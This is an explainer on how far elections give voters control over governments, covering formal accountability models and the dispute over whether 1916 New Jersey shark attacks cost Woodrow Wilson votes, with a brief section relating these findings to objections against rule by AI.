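# How weakly elections let voters control governments, and what that implies for rule by AI

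## What it means for voters to control a government

In a representative democracy, citizens choose their rulers at regular elections, and the rulers then make laws that bind everyone. Most defenders of this system assume that elections give voters some control over what governments do. Political scientists have tested that assumption in various ways, and many of them doubt it. The best-known form of this doubt is democratic realism, the view that elections neither carry out the popular will nor reliably reward good government. Achen and Bartels set out this view in *Democracy for Realists* (2016).

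Much of the evidence concerns incumbents, the politicians or parties in office at the time of an election. Woodrow Wilson, US president since 1913, was the incumbent in the 1916 election. In 2000 the Democrats were the incumbent party, although their candidate, Al Gore, was vice-president rather than president.

### Four meanings of control

Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, describe government as a chain of steps. Citizens' interests and values, combined with their beliefs about which policies work, give them preferences over policies, which they signal through votes, polls and protests. Politicians then adopt policies, which combine with circumstances such as a bad harvest or a foreign recession to produce outcomes. At the end of the term, voters look at the outcomes and keep the government or dismiss it. Voters might exert control at several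 points on this chain, and "control" means something different at each.

Voters might control a government by **choosing its policies in advance**. Parties publish programmes, voters pick one, and the winner carries it out. Political scientists call the winning programme a mandate. It has no legal force, because citizens in representative systems can criticise and make demands but cannot give their rulers binding instructions, as Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (2012) point out in *Elections and Representation*, a chapter first printed in 1999. Nor would voters always want a promise kept. Manin and colleagues imagine a party that wins by promising economic security and then discovers that its predecessor had hidden an empty treasury. Voters who could see the accounts might prefer a change of course. Because they cannot, and the new government's explanation sounds self-serving, they will sometimes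 punish a justified change and sometimes forgive an unjustified one.

**Sanctioning** is the way elections discourage bad conduct by threatening officials with loss of office. It works even if voters have no opinion about policy, because they can wait to see the results and vote accordingly. For example, a mayor who would like to give the road contract to her cousin hesitates because she expects voters to notice the potholes and vote against her.

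Elections may also replace worse officeholders with better ones, which is **selection**. Selection is easy to confuse with sanctioning, since in both cases voters look at a record and vote someone out. The difference shows when an officeholder cannot run again. Voters can no longer threaten a final-term president with losing re-election, but they still benefit from selection if they chose someone honest and able.

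The last meaning is **removability**: the governed can replace their rulers by a regular procedure and without violence. The philosopher Karl Popper, in an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), held that there are only two forms of state, those in which people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those in which they cannot. Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, defines a democratic regime by the freedom to choose and remove governments. People who have always had that freedom tend to overestimate how secure it is. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, counts 555 elections and 320 coups through which power has changed hands since the Second World War. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski adds that the prospect of a change of government can be enough to keep conflicts peaceful. A party that expects another chance in a few years has less reason to take up arms.

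Some of these kinds of control demand much more of voters than others. To choose policies in advance, voters need views on the issues and a fair idea of which party shares them. To sanction or select politicians, they can do without these, but they have to tell a government's work apart from its luck. Removing a government takes hardly any judgement, only an honest count and a loser who leaves office. Evidence that voters judge badly therefore weakens the claims that elections discipline politicians or pick good ones much more than it weakens the claim that elections let people change their rulers.

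### The folk theory of democracy

The *folk theory of democracy*, as Achen and Bartels call it, holds that citizens choose policies through elections and governments then carry them out. In one version citizens elect people who share their views, and in another they settle questions themselves by referendum. In both, the majority's wishes become policy, and the government's right to rule rests on the people's consent. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the idea its usual academic wording when he called the continued responsiveness of government to its citizens' preferences a key characteristic of democracy.

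To test whether voters control a government, researchers use two measures that are easy to confuse, responsiveness and congruence. Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes when public opinion changes. If support for a higher minimum wage climbs from 40 to 60 per cent and the legislature then raises the wage, policy has responded. Congruence is the share of cases in which policy matches what the majority wants. If the law matches a clear majority view on six questions out of ten, congruence is 60 per cent. A legislature could adjust a tax every time opinion shifted but still keep it well above the level most people want, so responsiveness would be high and congruence poor.

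Even with complete data on voters' preferences, "what the majority wants" may not pick out a single policy. Manin and colleagues adapt an example in which voters each want more, less or the same amount of social spending, and likewise of military spending. Of 100 voters distributed as in their example, 51 prefer more military spending alone to no change, and 52 prefer more of both to more military spending alone. But no change beats more of both by 45 to 36, with 19 voters indifferent. Each of the three plans loses to one of the others, so whichever one a government adopts, it can claim a majority for its choice and its opponents can claim a majority against it.

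Survey research raised more practical doubts. Achen and Bartels argue that most citizens pay little attention to politics and vote on how the times feel and on party loyalties usually acquired in childhood. Voters who agree with their party have often taken their opinions from it. *Democracy for realists* (Achen and Bartels 2016), an essay that condenses the book, uses the US federal budget deficit as an example. The deficit fell by more than half during Bill Clinton's first term, but in a 1996 survey most Republicans believed it had grown. Moderately well-informed Republicans were further from the truth than the least informed, because they knew enough about politics to infer what a Republican ought to think about a Democratic president but didn't know the actual figure. Democrats similarly denied Ronald Reagan's success against inflation.

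If this is right, agreement between voters and their party is weak evidence that the voters are in charge, because the party may have produced both the voters' opinions and the policy.

### Retrospective voting as a less demanding alternative

The economist Joseph Schumpeter had already rejected the folk theory in 1942. He defined democracy as a competition among would-be leaders for the people's vote, in which the people only accept or refuse them. He said little about how voters should decide whom to accept. In *The Responsible Electorate* (1966), the American political scientist V. O. Key argued that voters mainly judge what has already happened, and his account became the most influential in the field. Voting for or against incumbents according to how things went while they governed is called retrospective voting.

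Politicians had long suspected as much. In 1879 Benjamin Disraeli, then British prime minister, wrote to a colleague that after four bad harvests, the only danger to his government was a fifth. He lost the election the next spring. Key, who summed up his argument as "voters are not fools," treated the habit as a defence of democracy and looked for it in survey data. He compared people who switched parties between one presidential election and the next with people who did not. When Franklin Roosevelt sought re-election, poorer and blue-collar voters, who were presumed to have gained from his New Deal programmes, were less likely than business and professional people to desert him for the Republicans. In 1936, supporters of compulsory old-age insurance were also less likely to desert him than its opponents were.

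Gerald Kramer's 1971 article used national totals rather than surveys to relate the vote in 34 congressional elections between 1896 and 1964 to income, unemployment and inflation. He concluded that economic fluctuations accounted for about half of the variation in the congressional vote, and that changes in real income per head during the election year mattered most. Achen and Bartels later based one of their main criticisms on the same election-year pattern in presidential contests.

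Morris Fiorina gave the fullest statement of the idea that voters judge governments by their results in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981). He argued that voters do not need to know a government's economic or foreign policy because they can feel its effects, such as lost jobs, soldiers killed abroad and dangerous streets. In his account, each citizen keeps a "running tally" of good and bad experiences under each party, so party loyalty is partly a memory of past performance. He also used repeated interviews with the same people to show that their judgements of past performance changed their party attachments.

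This idea appealed to people who had spent careers documenting how little voters know, because it doesn't require voters to know about legislation. It also leaves leaders free to find solutions that no voter has thought of, and holds them accountable for the results.

Achen and Bartels stress a weakness in the survey evidence for economic voting. People who have already decided to back the president may say for that reason that the economy is doing well. Kramer pointed out in 1983 that the national economy is the same for every respondent to a single survey, so differences in how people describe it must come from partisanship, personal or local circumstances, or error. Two methods avoid this problem. Kramer compared election results with official economic figures, which don't depend on voters' political loyalties. Gabriel Lenz, in work published in 2012, re-interviewed the same people over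 time and found that their policy preferences had surprisingly little influence on their votes, while their judgements of performance, above all on the economy, did have an influence. Achen and Bartels accept that economic voting is real and large, but they deny that it does for democracy what Key and Fiorina hoped.

### What the realists object to

Fiorina's argument works only if voters know which changes in their lives the government caused. Achen and Bartels imagine a voter who slips on the ice on the way to the polls and breaks a leg. He is worse off, but nobody thinks he should hold the president responsible. They call it *blind retrospection* when voters punish or reward incumbents for things the incumbents could not affect. Often voters are reacting to an irrelevant event, one that changes their mood or welfare but carries no information about how well the incumbent governs. Achen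 and Bartels claim to find this error on a large scale. Their most famous claim is that Wilson lost votes because of a run of shark attacks, but other researchers dispute it.

Achen and Bartels also find that voters in US presidential elections respond almost entirely to income growth in the months just before the vote, although growth over the whole term is a better measure of both how people have fared and how competent the government is. A less discussed worry is that voters may not know how they are doing. Fiorina assumed that people can tell when their neighbourhood has become unsafe or their water foul, but Achen and Bartels doubt it.

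They conclude from this that the choice between the candidates in a competitive two-party system is close to a coin toss, because voters mostly follow their parties and the swings that decide the result come mainly from factors outside the government's control. In their own account, which starts from social identity, people vote as members of religious, ethnic, occupational and other groups and pick up their opinions through those groups. They offer no plan for reform, though they think ordinary people's interests count only when well-organised groups press for them.

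History News Network's *Review of “Democracy for Realists” by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels* accepts most of the book's case against voters' competence but finds it too pessimistic. Ignorant voters can still punish a failure too big to miss, and the reviewer suggests this is one reason democracies almost never suffer mass famine. Voters may therefore be able to sanction governments for catastrophes but not for ordinary policy.

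### Legitimacy, algocracy and opacity

None of this settles whether a government is legitimate, meaning that it has a moral right to rule. A government can be accepted or produce good results without having that right. An occupying army might run the country well and meet no resistance, but most people would still say it had no right to govern.

Algocracy is government in which algorithms make or heavily shape public decisions, as when a program determines who loses a welfare payment and a clerk only mails the letter. Opacity means that the people subject to a decision process cannot understand how it works. For example, a claimant may learn that a risk score disqualified her, but no official can explain how the score was produced. The process could be opaque even if the agency published all its code, because she might still not understand it.

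The findings about voters bear on a natural objection to rule by AI. If an AI system held final authority over a state and nobody could vote it out, the governed would have no control over their ruler. But if citizens hardly control elected governments either, that objection may seem weaker, and the moral gap between the two kinds of rule narrower. Achen and Bartels do not draw this conclusion, and the History News Network reviewer notes that they do not even propose moving power from voters to experts. Whether the conclusion is justified depends on which kind of control the objector cares about and how well the evidence that voters lack each kind holds up.

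### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that real voters and politicians fit them. In a natural experiment, an event such as a drought or a change in election rules reaches some places and not others more or less by chance. Comparing those places can show that the event changed votes or conduct there, but not that it would do so elsewhere, and with few places a coincidence can look like an effect. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide at random who sees what, so they can be confident about cause within the task they set, but much less confident that people behave the same way in a real election with parties, campaigns and neighbours. Statistical comparisons of opinion with policy can show how often the two agree or move together, but not, by themselves, which moved the other. Comparisons between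 regimes can show whether people under elected governments live longer or grow richer, but countries that hold elections differ from others in wealth, history and much else, and no statistical adjustment removes every difference. Case reports can show how a particular failure happened and who corrected it, but not how often such failures go uncorrected.

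## Models of how elections discipline politicians

Voters judge governments by results that depend on both effort and luck. Theorists have asked how much control such voters could have over their rulers if they used their votes as well as possible.

### Re-election by results

John Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) models voters who know nothing about policy and ignore campaign promises, since nobody can make a winner keep them. All politicians have the same abilities and aims, so voters cannot find a better one and can only try to make the current one work harder. In each term the officeholder learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how much effort to make. The result is her effort multiplied by the conditions. Voters see the result but not her effort or the conditions, and they re-elect her only if the result reaches a threshold.

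If conditions are good enough, she does exactly as much as the threshold requires, because anything extra earns her nothing. If conditions are so bad that reaching the threshold would take more effort than the office is worth to her, she makes no effort and accepts defeat. Voters can therefore ask for too much as well as too little. Suppose keeping office is worth 10 units of effort to her, voters get her effort multiplied by conditions, and conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If voters demand 5, she meets the threshold whenever conditions are 0.5 or better, so they get 5 half the time, an average of 2.5. If they demand 8, she tries only when conditions are 0.8 or better, and the average drops to 1.6. If they demand 2, she tries four times out of five, but the average is again 1.6.

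This calculation treats the value of keeping office as a fixed number, and Ferejohn made the same simplification when he concluded that voters should keep one threshold for ever. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment*, point out that the value of office depends on how demanding voters will be later. An officeholder who expects leniency in future has more to lose by being voted out now. Voters therefore do best by starting with a high threshold and lowering it over time. In the case they solve in full, where a defeated politician never returns, the incumbent's chance of re-election is 50 per cent at the first election, rises to about 62 per cent at the second, and levels off near 68 per cent. Growing leniency might therefore get more work out of politicians, even if voters seem to be tiring of holding them to account.

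Two of Ferejohn's other results still hold after the correction, at least under some assumptions. Voters have more control when office is worth more to politicians, and less when a defeated politician can expect to return soon. A party loses less from defeat in a strict two-party system, where it returns to office as soon as its rival fails, than in a system of many small parties. Challengers matter in this model only because voters can replace the incumbent with one of them. If politicians agreed to take turns in office, or a single party controlled who could stand, voters would have no real alternative, and Ferejohn suggests that one-party states may work this way.

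The model so far has a single voter, or many who want the same thing. Ferejohn also considered voters who each care only about their own share of what the government provides, and found that they lose control of the incumbent. She needs only a bare majority, so with three voters she satisfies the two who ask for least and ignores the third. The third would do better to ask for slightly less than one of the others. Voters keep underbidding each other until they all ask for nothing and the incumbent does nothing. They can avoid this if they all judge the government by a total, such as national income. Ferejohn thought this might help explain why surveys often find people voting on the state of the national economy rather than on their own finances, though he left open how voters would come to agree on the measure.

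### Choosing better politicians

Ferejohn's voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat to dismiss a politician, because the replacement is exactly as good. James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) considers what happens when politicians differ. Fearon calls one person accountable to another when she is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other has the power to reward or punish her for how she does it. Voters formally have that power, but they may not want to use it.

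By election day, voters cannot recover what a lazy incumbent failed to do, so anyone who cares about the next four years will choose the candidate who looks better for those years. Consider a capable governor who coasted through her term and now faces a challenger whom everybody thinks less capable. Voters would like to punish her, but they expect the challenger to be worse, so they re-elect her. She could foresee this when she decided to coast, so the threat of losing office did not deter her. Even a small difference between the candidates is enough to make the threat ineffective.

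Incumbents can still have a reason to work hard if voters are unsure which politicians are capable. A good result makes an incumbent look like a better choice for the next term, so she works to produce one. Voters who are only trying to select the better candidate therefore also discipline the incumbent. Fearon thinks many voters see elections as a way of finding good people. Voters tend to favour term limits and to distrust politicians who seem hungry for office, which would be odd if they relied on the desire for office to keep politicians in line.

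### What irrelevant events do to the incentive

In both accounts, an incumbent works because a good result improves her chances of re-election, and irrelevant events weaken that link. In an example with invented numbers and no irrelevant events, another term in office is worth 10 to an incumbent, and the burden of a term of real effort is 2 on the same scale. Effort raises the chance of a good result from 0.4 to 0.7. Voters re-elect her after a good result and dismiss her after a bad one, so effort adds 0.3 to her chance of staying. That is worth 3 to her, which is more than the burden of 2, so she works.

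Now suppose that an event she cannot affect, such as a drought or a jump in the world oil price, happens with probability s and turns voters against her whatever the result. Her effort can make a difference only if the event does not happen, so its expected benefit to her is (1 − s) × 0.3 × 10. She works if this is at least 2, which means s is at most one-third.

| Probability of the event (s) | Re-election chance with effort | Re-election chance without effort | Value of effort to her | Does she work? |
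|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 3.0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 56% | 32% | 2.4 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 47% | 27% | 2.0 | Just worth it |
| 0.5 | 35% | 20% | 1.5 | No |

Her reason to work shrinks steadily as s rises, but she keeps working until s passes one-third. The chance of a good result then drops from 0.7 to 0.4. Across many incumbents the decline would be smoother, because the cost of effort varies among them. An incumbent whose cost is 1 keeps working until s reaches two-thirds, while one whose cost is 2.9 stops by the time s reaches 0.04. Good luck does the same harm as bad luck, because an incumbent who expects a foreign boom to get her reelected also has less reason to work.

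Achen and Bartels argue that blind retrospection makes incumbents less diligent and makes voters worse at judging good incumbents. The table also shows the second effect. If some incumbents worked hard from habit, voters would wrongly dismiss 30 per cent of them when there were no irrelevant events, and 65 per cent when s was 0.5.

A ruler whom nobody can remove keeps the 10 whatever happens, so effort costs her 2 and gains her nothing at any s. The elected incumbent has a reason to work if s is below one-third, but above that she behaves no better than the unremovable ruler. Evidence that voters sometimes punish governments for bad luck is therefore not enough to show that the two behave alike. Bad luck would have to decide elections so often that effort was no longer worth its cost to the elected incumbent.

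The calculation leaves out rulers who want to govern well anyway. Suppose a ruler values a good result for its own sake by an amount g, on the same scale as the 10. Effort is then worthwhile if 0.3 × ((1 − s) × 10 + g) is at least 2. An unremovable ruler will work if g is at least about 6.7, while an elected one will work even at s = 0.5 if g is at least about 1.7. Elections reduce how much public spirit a ruler needs to govern well, but a ruler with enough of it will govern well without them. If people overestimate an unremovable ruler's public spirit, though, they have no regular way to replace her.

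The model also leaves out courts, newspapers and party colleagues, any of which might restrain an officeholder between elections, and it assumes that voters can recognise a good result. An incumbent may find it easier to conceal a bad result than to prevent one.

### Why rational voters may punish incumbents after a disaster

Researchers usually infer from election returns that voters have turned against an incumbent for no good reason. If a flood hits some counties and the incumbent's party loses votes there, they conclude that people blamed the government for the weather. Achen and Bartels wrote in 2004 that voters who assign responsibility sensibly "should be entirely unresponsive to natural disasters, at least on average." The blog post *Political Scapegoating* uses a similar benchmark, in which rational voters punish a worse-than-average response to bad weather and reward a better-than-average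 one. This seems to imply that incumbents' gains and losses should balance out.

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg 2018) shows that voters who punish incumbents after natural disasters need not be irrational. Suppose voters cannot see how well a governor has maintained the flood defences until a hurricane arrives. Two-thirds of incumbents are good at preparing, and voters think an untried challenger has a one-half chance of being good. Where no hurricane comes, voters learn nothing new and re-elect every incumbent, because the incumbent is more likely than the challenger to be good. Where one does come, they see the damage, keep the governors who prepared and dismiss the others. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that hurricanes cut the re-election rate from 100 per cent to 67 per cent, even though voters judged governors only on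 their preparation.

Their formal argument begins with a case in which the usual inference is sound. The result voters see equals the incumbent's quality, minus the harm done by the disaster, plus luck. Voters who know how big the disaster was can lower the result they require for reelection by the amount of harm, which leaves the incumbent's chances unchanged. But this works only if a disaster of a given size does the same harm under a good government as under a bad one.

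If a disaster does more damage under a bad government, as with the neglected flood defences, it widens the gap in results between good and bad governments, and voters can tell them apart more easily. Ashworth and colleagues say that such a disaster "amplifies" the effect of quality. A disaster can also "mute" it. A governor who is good at attracting investors will normally have a stronger economy, but after an earthquake investment may stop no matter who is in charge, and voters then can't use the economy to judge the governor.

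Whether extra information helps or hurts an incumbent depends on who was ahead. If she would win when voters learn nothing, a disaster that reveals her quality can only hurt her chances, and if she would lose, it can only help them. Ashworth and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for luck. Revealing disasters lower an incumbent's chances of re-election if voters rate her at least as highly as her challenger and give the challenger no better than an even chance of being good. They raise her chances if voters rate the challenger at least as highly as her and give the challenger at least an even chance of being good. The only exception is a race in which voters give both candidates exactly an even chance of being good. Disasters that mute the effect of quality do the reverse in each case. A flood could therefore make a popular mayor lose or an unpopular one win without any voter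 making a mistake.

This shows that a drop in votes after a disaster doesn't prove voters irrational, but it isn't evidence that they actually reason this way. To find out, a researcher would need to know how voters rated both candidates beforehand and whether that kind of disaster helps distinguish good governments from bad ones. The argument also doesn't apply to events that reveal nothing about the government. Ashworth and colleagues give the example of defeats in college sport, which would point to irrationality if they affected votes, though researchers disagree about whether they do. In a summary for the journal's website, they call the voter-irrationality critique of democracy "at best premature," partly because even irrational voters may get decent government.

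### When better-informed voters get worse government

*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) argues that studying voters alone can't show how well they will be governed, because politicians adjust to what voters know and how they decide. In the paper's models, making voters better informed or more rational sometimes improves government and sometimes makes it worse.

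Fearon's reasoning suggests that better information about politicians could weaken sanctioning. Suppose a newspaper reveals, just before the vote, exactly how capable the incumbent is. Voters choose better because they no longer have to guess her ability from her results. But if she expects the article, she has less reason to work, because good results will no longer change voters' opinion of her. Voters may gain or lose overall, depending on whether the better selection outweighs the weaker sanctioning.

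Voters can also be worse off if they see what a leader decides but not whether it worked. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled this problem in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). A leader panders when she chooses a popular policy although her own information suggests that it is wrong. Leaders in the model can pander even though they want good policy as well as re-election.

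Suppose that in an epidemic voters think there is a 70 per cent chance that closing the border is right. Half of all leaders are experts who always know the right answer, and the rest get advice that is correct 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary leader advised to keep the border open should conclude that there is about a 63 per cent chance that this is right. But experts close the border 70 per cent of the time, while ordinary leaders who follow their advice close it only 62 per cent of the time. If the ordinary leader keeps it open, voters' estimate of the chance that she is an expert falls from 50 to 44 per cent. She then loses to a challenger whose chance they put at 50 per cent, so if she cares enough about office she closes the border.

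Pandering tends to limit itself. If every ordinary leader closed the border, only experts would ever keep it open, so keeping it open would win votes. With these numbers, in equilibrium, ordinary leaders who are advised to keep the border open close it anyway about one time in five. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also find that a leader who is far ahead or far behind has little to gain by pandering, and that one whose voters will see the outcome before they vote does better by choosing the right policy.

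Smart and Sturm (2013) reach a similar conclusion in work on term limits. The rewards of future terms can make even public-spirited politicians unwilling to act in voters' interests if doing so would reduce their chance of re-election. A ruler nobody can remove has an advantage in this one respect, because she can make unpopular decisions without losing office, but the same freedom lets her ignore voters when they are right.

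### Rational ignorance and errors that cancel

Most voters have little reason to learn more about politics, even though doing so might solve some of these problems. The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation, now known as rational ignorance, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose a voter would be $1,000 better off if the better candidate won, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Learning enough to pick the right candidate is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her. She has more reason to spend time choosing a toaster, because she gets the one she chooses. Learning is worth more to her if she also cares about the gains to millions of fellow citizens, and some people follow politics out of duty or enjoyment. But Downs's argument explains why ignorance is common without assuming that voters are stupid.

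Widespread ignorance need not lead to bad election results. Suppose that in an electorate of one million, 900,000 people know nothing and in effect toss a coin, while 100,000 know which candidate is better and vote for her. Chance will typically move the coin-tossers' total only about 500 votes from an even split, far fewer than the 100,000 informed votes, so the better candidate wins. She would still be almost certain to win with only 10,000 informed voters. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a related result that doesn't require an informed minority. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

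This result depends on voters' mistakes being independent. Suppose a drought puts the 900,000 uninformed voters in a bad mood and 56 per cent of them vote against the incumbent, who is the better candidate. She gets 396,000 of their votes and all 100,000 informed votes, but loses with 496,000 of the million cast. In a larger electorate with the same proportions, her defeat would be more certain because random variation would be less likely to change the result. Party loyalty can also produce shared errors, like those Republicans made about Clinton's record and Democrats made about Reagan's. The two parties' errors then point in opposite directions, but they cancel only if the two groups are about the same size.

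The drought in the worked example is a shared error of this kind because it affects a whole region at once. If voters were instead angry on election day for private reasons, such as a parking ticket or a quarrel at home, their anger would hardly affect the total and s would be close to zero.

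## The 1916 shark attacks and the dispute over their effect on votes

Achen and Bartels believe that shark attacks on the New Jersey shore lost Woodrow Wilson votes in 1916. Much of the dispute is about how researchers can tell a real effect from a coincidence.

### The attacks

Between 1 and 12 July 1916, sharks attacked five people in New Jersey and killed four of them, according to the Florida Museum (2016). Thousands of people had gone to the seaside that summer, during a heat wave and a polio epidemic. One person died at Beach Haven and another at Spring Lake, both small ocean resorts, and two died in a river at Matawan, away from the beaches. Most scientists had believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, and the deaths made news across the country.

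The resorts lost much of their high season. In the second week of July, on some of the best beach days of the year, hotels and guest houses from Cape May to Spring Lake reported an average of three-quarters of their rooms empty. The town of Wildwood offered $1,000 for killing a man-eating shark, and the congressman for Atlantic County asked for $5,000 in federal money to exterminate the sharks. IFLScience's *Did Deadly Shark Attacks Influence The 1916 Presidential Election?* reports that Wilson, urged by his Treasury secretary, authorised the Coast Guard to fend off the sharks. In November Wilson won a second term but lost New Jersey to the Republican candidate, Charles Evans Hughes.

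Achen came across the story in the early 2000s, when he saw two books about the attacks in a bookshop near the Princeton campus, according to Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016). He and Bartels saw the attacks as a test of blind retrospection, because presidents cannot control shark attacks.

### The loss in the shore counties

Achen and Bartels compared Atlantic, Cape May, Monmouth and Ocean, the four counties that depended on beach tourism, with the rest of New Jersey. They used Wilson's share of the vote in each county in 1912 to predict his share in 1916. In 1912 he had faced two Republicans, the sitting president, William Howard Taft, and Theodore Roosevelt, who ran for his own Progressive Party. Most of their voters went to Hughes in 1916, and Wilson's share in the state hardly changed.

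The calculation also adjusts for what Achen and Bartels call machine counties. Party machines found jobs and favours for their supporters and expected their votes in return. Many Irish and German Americans disliked Wilson's leaning towards Britain in the First World War, and in 1916 Democratic machines in immigrant cities often campaigned for him half-heartedly or worked against him. Achen and Bartels therefore made a separate adjustment for Bergen, Essex, Hudson and Union, four populous counties with many immigrants. They then left Essex out altogether, reducing the number of counties from 21 to 20.

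If Wilson won 40 per cent of a county's vote in 1912, the formula predicts that in 1916 he would get about 42.4 per cent in an ordinary county, 39.2 per cent in a shore county and 36.8 per cent in a machine county. The 3.2-point gap between ordinary and shore counties is the estimated effect of the shark attacks. Its 95 per cent interval, the range of losses that fit the data reasonably well under the usual assumptions, is 1.2 to 5.2 points.

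Achen and Bartels found much bigger drops in some towns, with Wilson's share falling by more than 8 points in both Beach Haven and Spring Lake. In Ocean County, most beach towns stand on two thin strips of sand close to similar towns on the mainland. A replication by the political scientists Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall found that the beach towns swung against Wilson by 12.8 points more than their mainland neighbours. In a passage quoted by the history site Bunk, Achen and Bartels put the loss in the beach communities at about ten points and called it a "near-earthquake" by American standards.

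### Fatal attacks in other places and years

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, reasoned that if voters punish presidents for shark attacks, the effect should appear outside New Jersey too. They listed all 97 fatal attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and compared each county that had one with other counties in the same state at the same election, allowing for how each county usually voted. After a fatal attack, the president's party did 0.5 points worse, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

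They also looked separately at attacks in election years, and at election-year attacks when the president himself was standing again, as in 1916. Incumbents did slightly better in these cases, by 0.2 and 0.9 points respectively, though again neither figure was distinguishable from zero. In other versions they treated every coastal county in the state as affected. None of the ten estimates was as large as one point, and in every version the data ruled out a loss greater than 2.2 points. One estimate, a loss of 0.7 points, was statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce an estimate that far from zero less than 5 per cent of the time. Ten independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

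Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks sway elections in general. In their account, an event beyond a president's control hurts him only if it costs people money and somebody publicly blames him for it. The New Jersey attacks met both conditions, but Achen and Bartels suspect that very few other attacks did.

Achen and Bartels also found no sign that voters punished incumbents for a plague of locusts or for the 1918 influenza. In their reply, they take this as support for their claim that voters punish incumbents for a disaster only when someone has clearly blamed the incumbents for it. Nobody had done so in these two cases. Fowler and Hall object that the book criticises voters for reacting to sharks and also for failing to react to the flu, so voters would have looked bad whatever the data showed.

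Fowler and Hall responded to the reply by announcing a "new consensus" that voters do not blame incumbents for about 99 per cent of recorded shark attacks. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes this approvingly in his blog post *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water*. But the 97 attacks do not refute the narrower claim about 1916, since few other clusters of deaths have emptied a whole coast in high season. Fowler himself, interviewed by the Solonian Institute, called four deaths in one place in one summer extremely unusual. This leaves Achen and Bartels with a difficulty, because they have to support a claim about a single event with evidence from that event.

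Their conditions also make the case seem less strange. If Wilson lost votes because the attacks cost hoteliers and shopkeepers a summer's income, this was economic voting of the kind Kramer found in national figures, and the voters did not ask what had caused the slump. That could still be blind retrospection, though Fowler suggests voters may have been reacting to how little the government did for them in a crisis.

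### How the choice of method changes the answer

To get their estimate, Achen and Bartels had to decide which counties the sharks affected, which counties to leave out and what else to adjust for. Gelman and the statistician Eric Loken call such decisions a "garden of forking paths." The usual test of significance assumes that the researcher planned one analysis and ran it. A researcher who makes these decisions after seeing the data may get a significant result when there is no effect, even without cheating and with a sensible reason for each decision.

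Fowler and Hall repeated the county analysis, changing one decision at a time:

| Version of the county analysis | Estimated loss to Wilson (points) | Significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Achen and Bartels's original | 3.2 | Yes |
| Essex put back in | 3.4 | Yes |
| Only the two counties where people died count as affected | 2.8 | No |
| Every coastal county counts as affected | 2.1 | Narrowly not |
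| No adjustment for machine counties | 2.3 | No |
| A list of machine counties from the 1960s | 2.1 | No |

They then ran 396 analyses, covering every combination of three definitions of an affected county, three ways of treating machine counties, two statistical methods, and either all 21 counties or all but one. In 91 per cent of them the loss was smaller than Achen and Bartels had estimated, and in 74 per cent it was not statistically significant. The shore stands out only when the machine counties are set apart. In the raw votes, several other counties turned against Wilson more sharply than the shore did.

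Achen and Bartels object that many of these alternatives make no historical sense, and on several points they are right. Counting every coastal county brings in Hudson, which had docks and warehouses instead of holiday beaches. Counting only the counties where people died leaves out Atlantic and Cape May, where hotels were also empty. The list of machine counties dates from half a century later. Fowler and Hall found it unclear why Essex was left out of the original analysis, but the book explains this on the page facing the results. The county's Democratic boss, Jim Smith, had fallen out with Wilson and opposed him throughout the 1912 campaign, so that year's vote there was a poor baseline for 1916.

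Achen and Bartels also tried adjustments that someone who knew nothing about New Jersey's bosses might have chosen. They replaced the machine counties with each county's proportion of immigrants, then with six urban counties that a historian had listed for another purpose, then with combinations of the two. The estimated loss stayed between 3.2 and 3.5 points and was significant each time. When they used the change in Wilson's vote between the two elections instead, the lowest estimate was 2.8.

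This is good evidence that the figure of 3.2 did not depend on one lucky set of choices. The shore counties moved away from Wilson by two or three points compared with similar counties elsewhere in the state. But all these versions compare the same four shore counties with the same inland ones, so if something other than sharks had turned shore voters against Wilson between 1912 and 1916, its effect would appear in every version.

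Fowler and Hall think 1912 was the unusual election. In the published version of their article, they plot the Democratic vote on the shore and elsewhere over several elections, and the gap is unusually wide in 1912, when Roosevelt's candidacy disrupted the normal contest. A swing between 1912 and 1916 might then be just a return to normal. Achen and Bartels reply that the plot weights small rural counties the same as large urban ones, and that the anomaly disappears if counties are weighted by population.

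### Where the voters of Seaside Heights went in 1912

The result for the beach towns of Ocean County depends on even less data. Achen and Bartels compared four beach towns with ten nearby towns. They left out Seaside Park because they believed it had split in two between the elections. Fowler and Hall checked the state's boundary records and found it had not. A new town, Seaside Heights, was formed next door from land in two other townships.

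Only 90 people voted in Seaside Park in 1916, but putting the town back in the comparison reduces the estimated loss from 12.8 points to 5.6, which is no longer statistically significant. After Fowler and Hall also accounted for towns whose boundaries really had moved, the estimate was between 2.9 and 4.2 points.

Achen and Bartels accept that the land that became Seaside Heights was not legally part of Seaside Park, but they argue that its residents voted in Seaside Park anyway. The residents officially came under Berkeley Township, whose only polling place in 1912 was on the mainland. To reach it they would have had to travel more than 11 miles with two train connections, or hire a boat and then a horse, because the area's first road bridge did not open until October 1914. They already collected their post and sent their children to school in Seaside Park. When the state legislature created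 Seaside Heights in 1913, it had to order Berkeley to draw up a list of the area's voters, which suggests that Berkeley had no such list.

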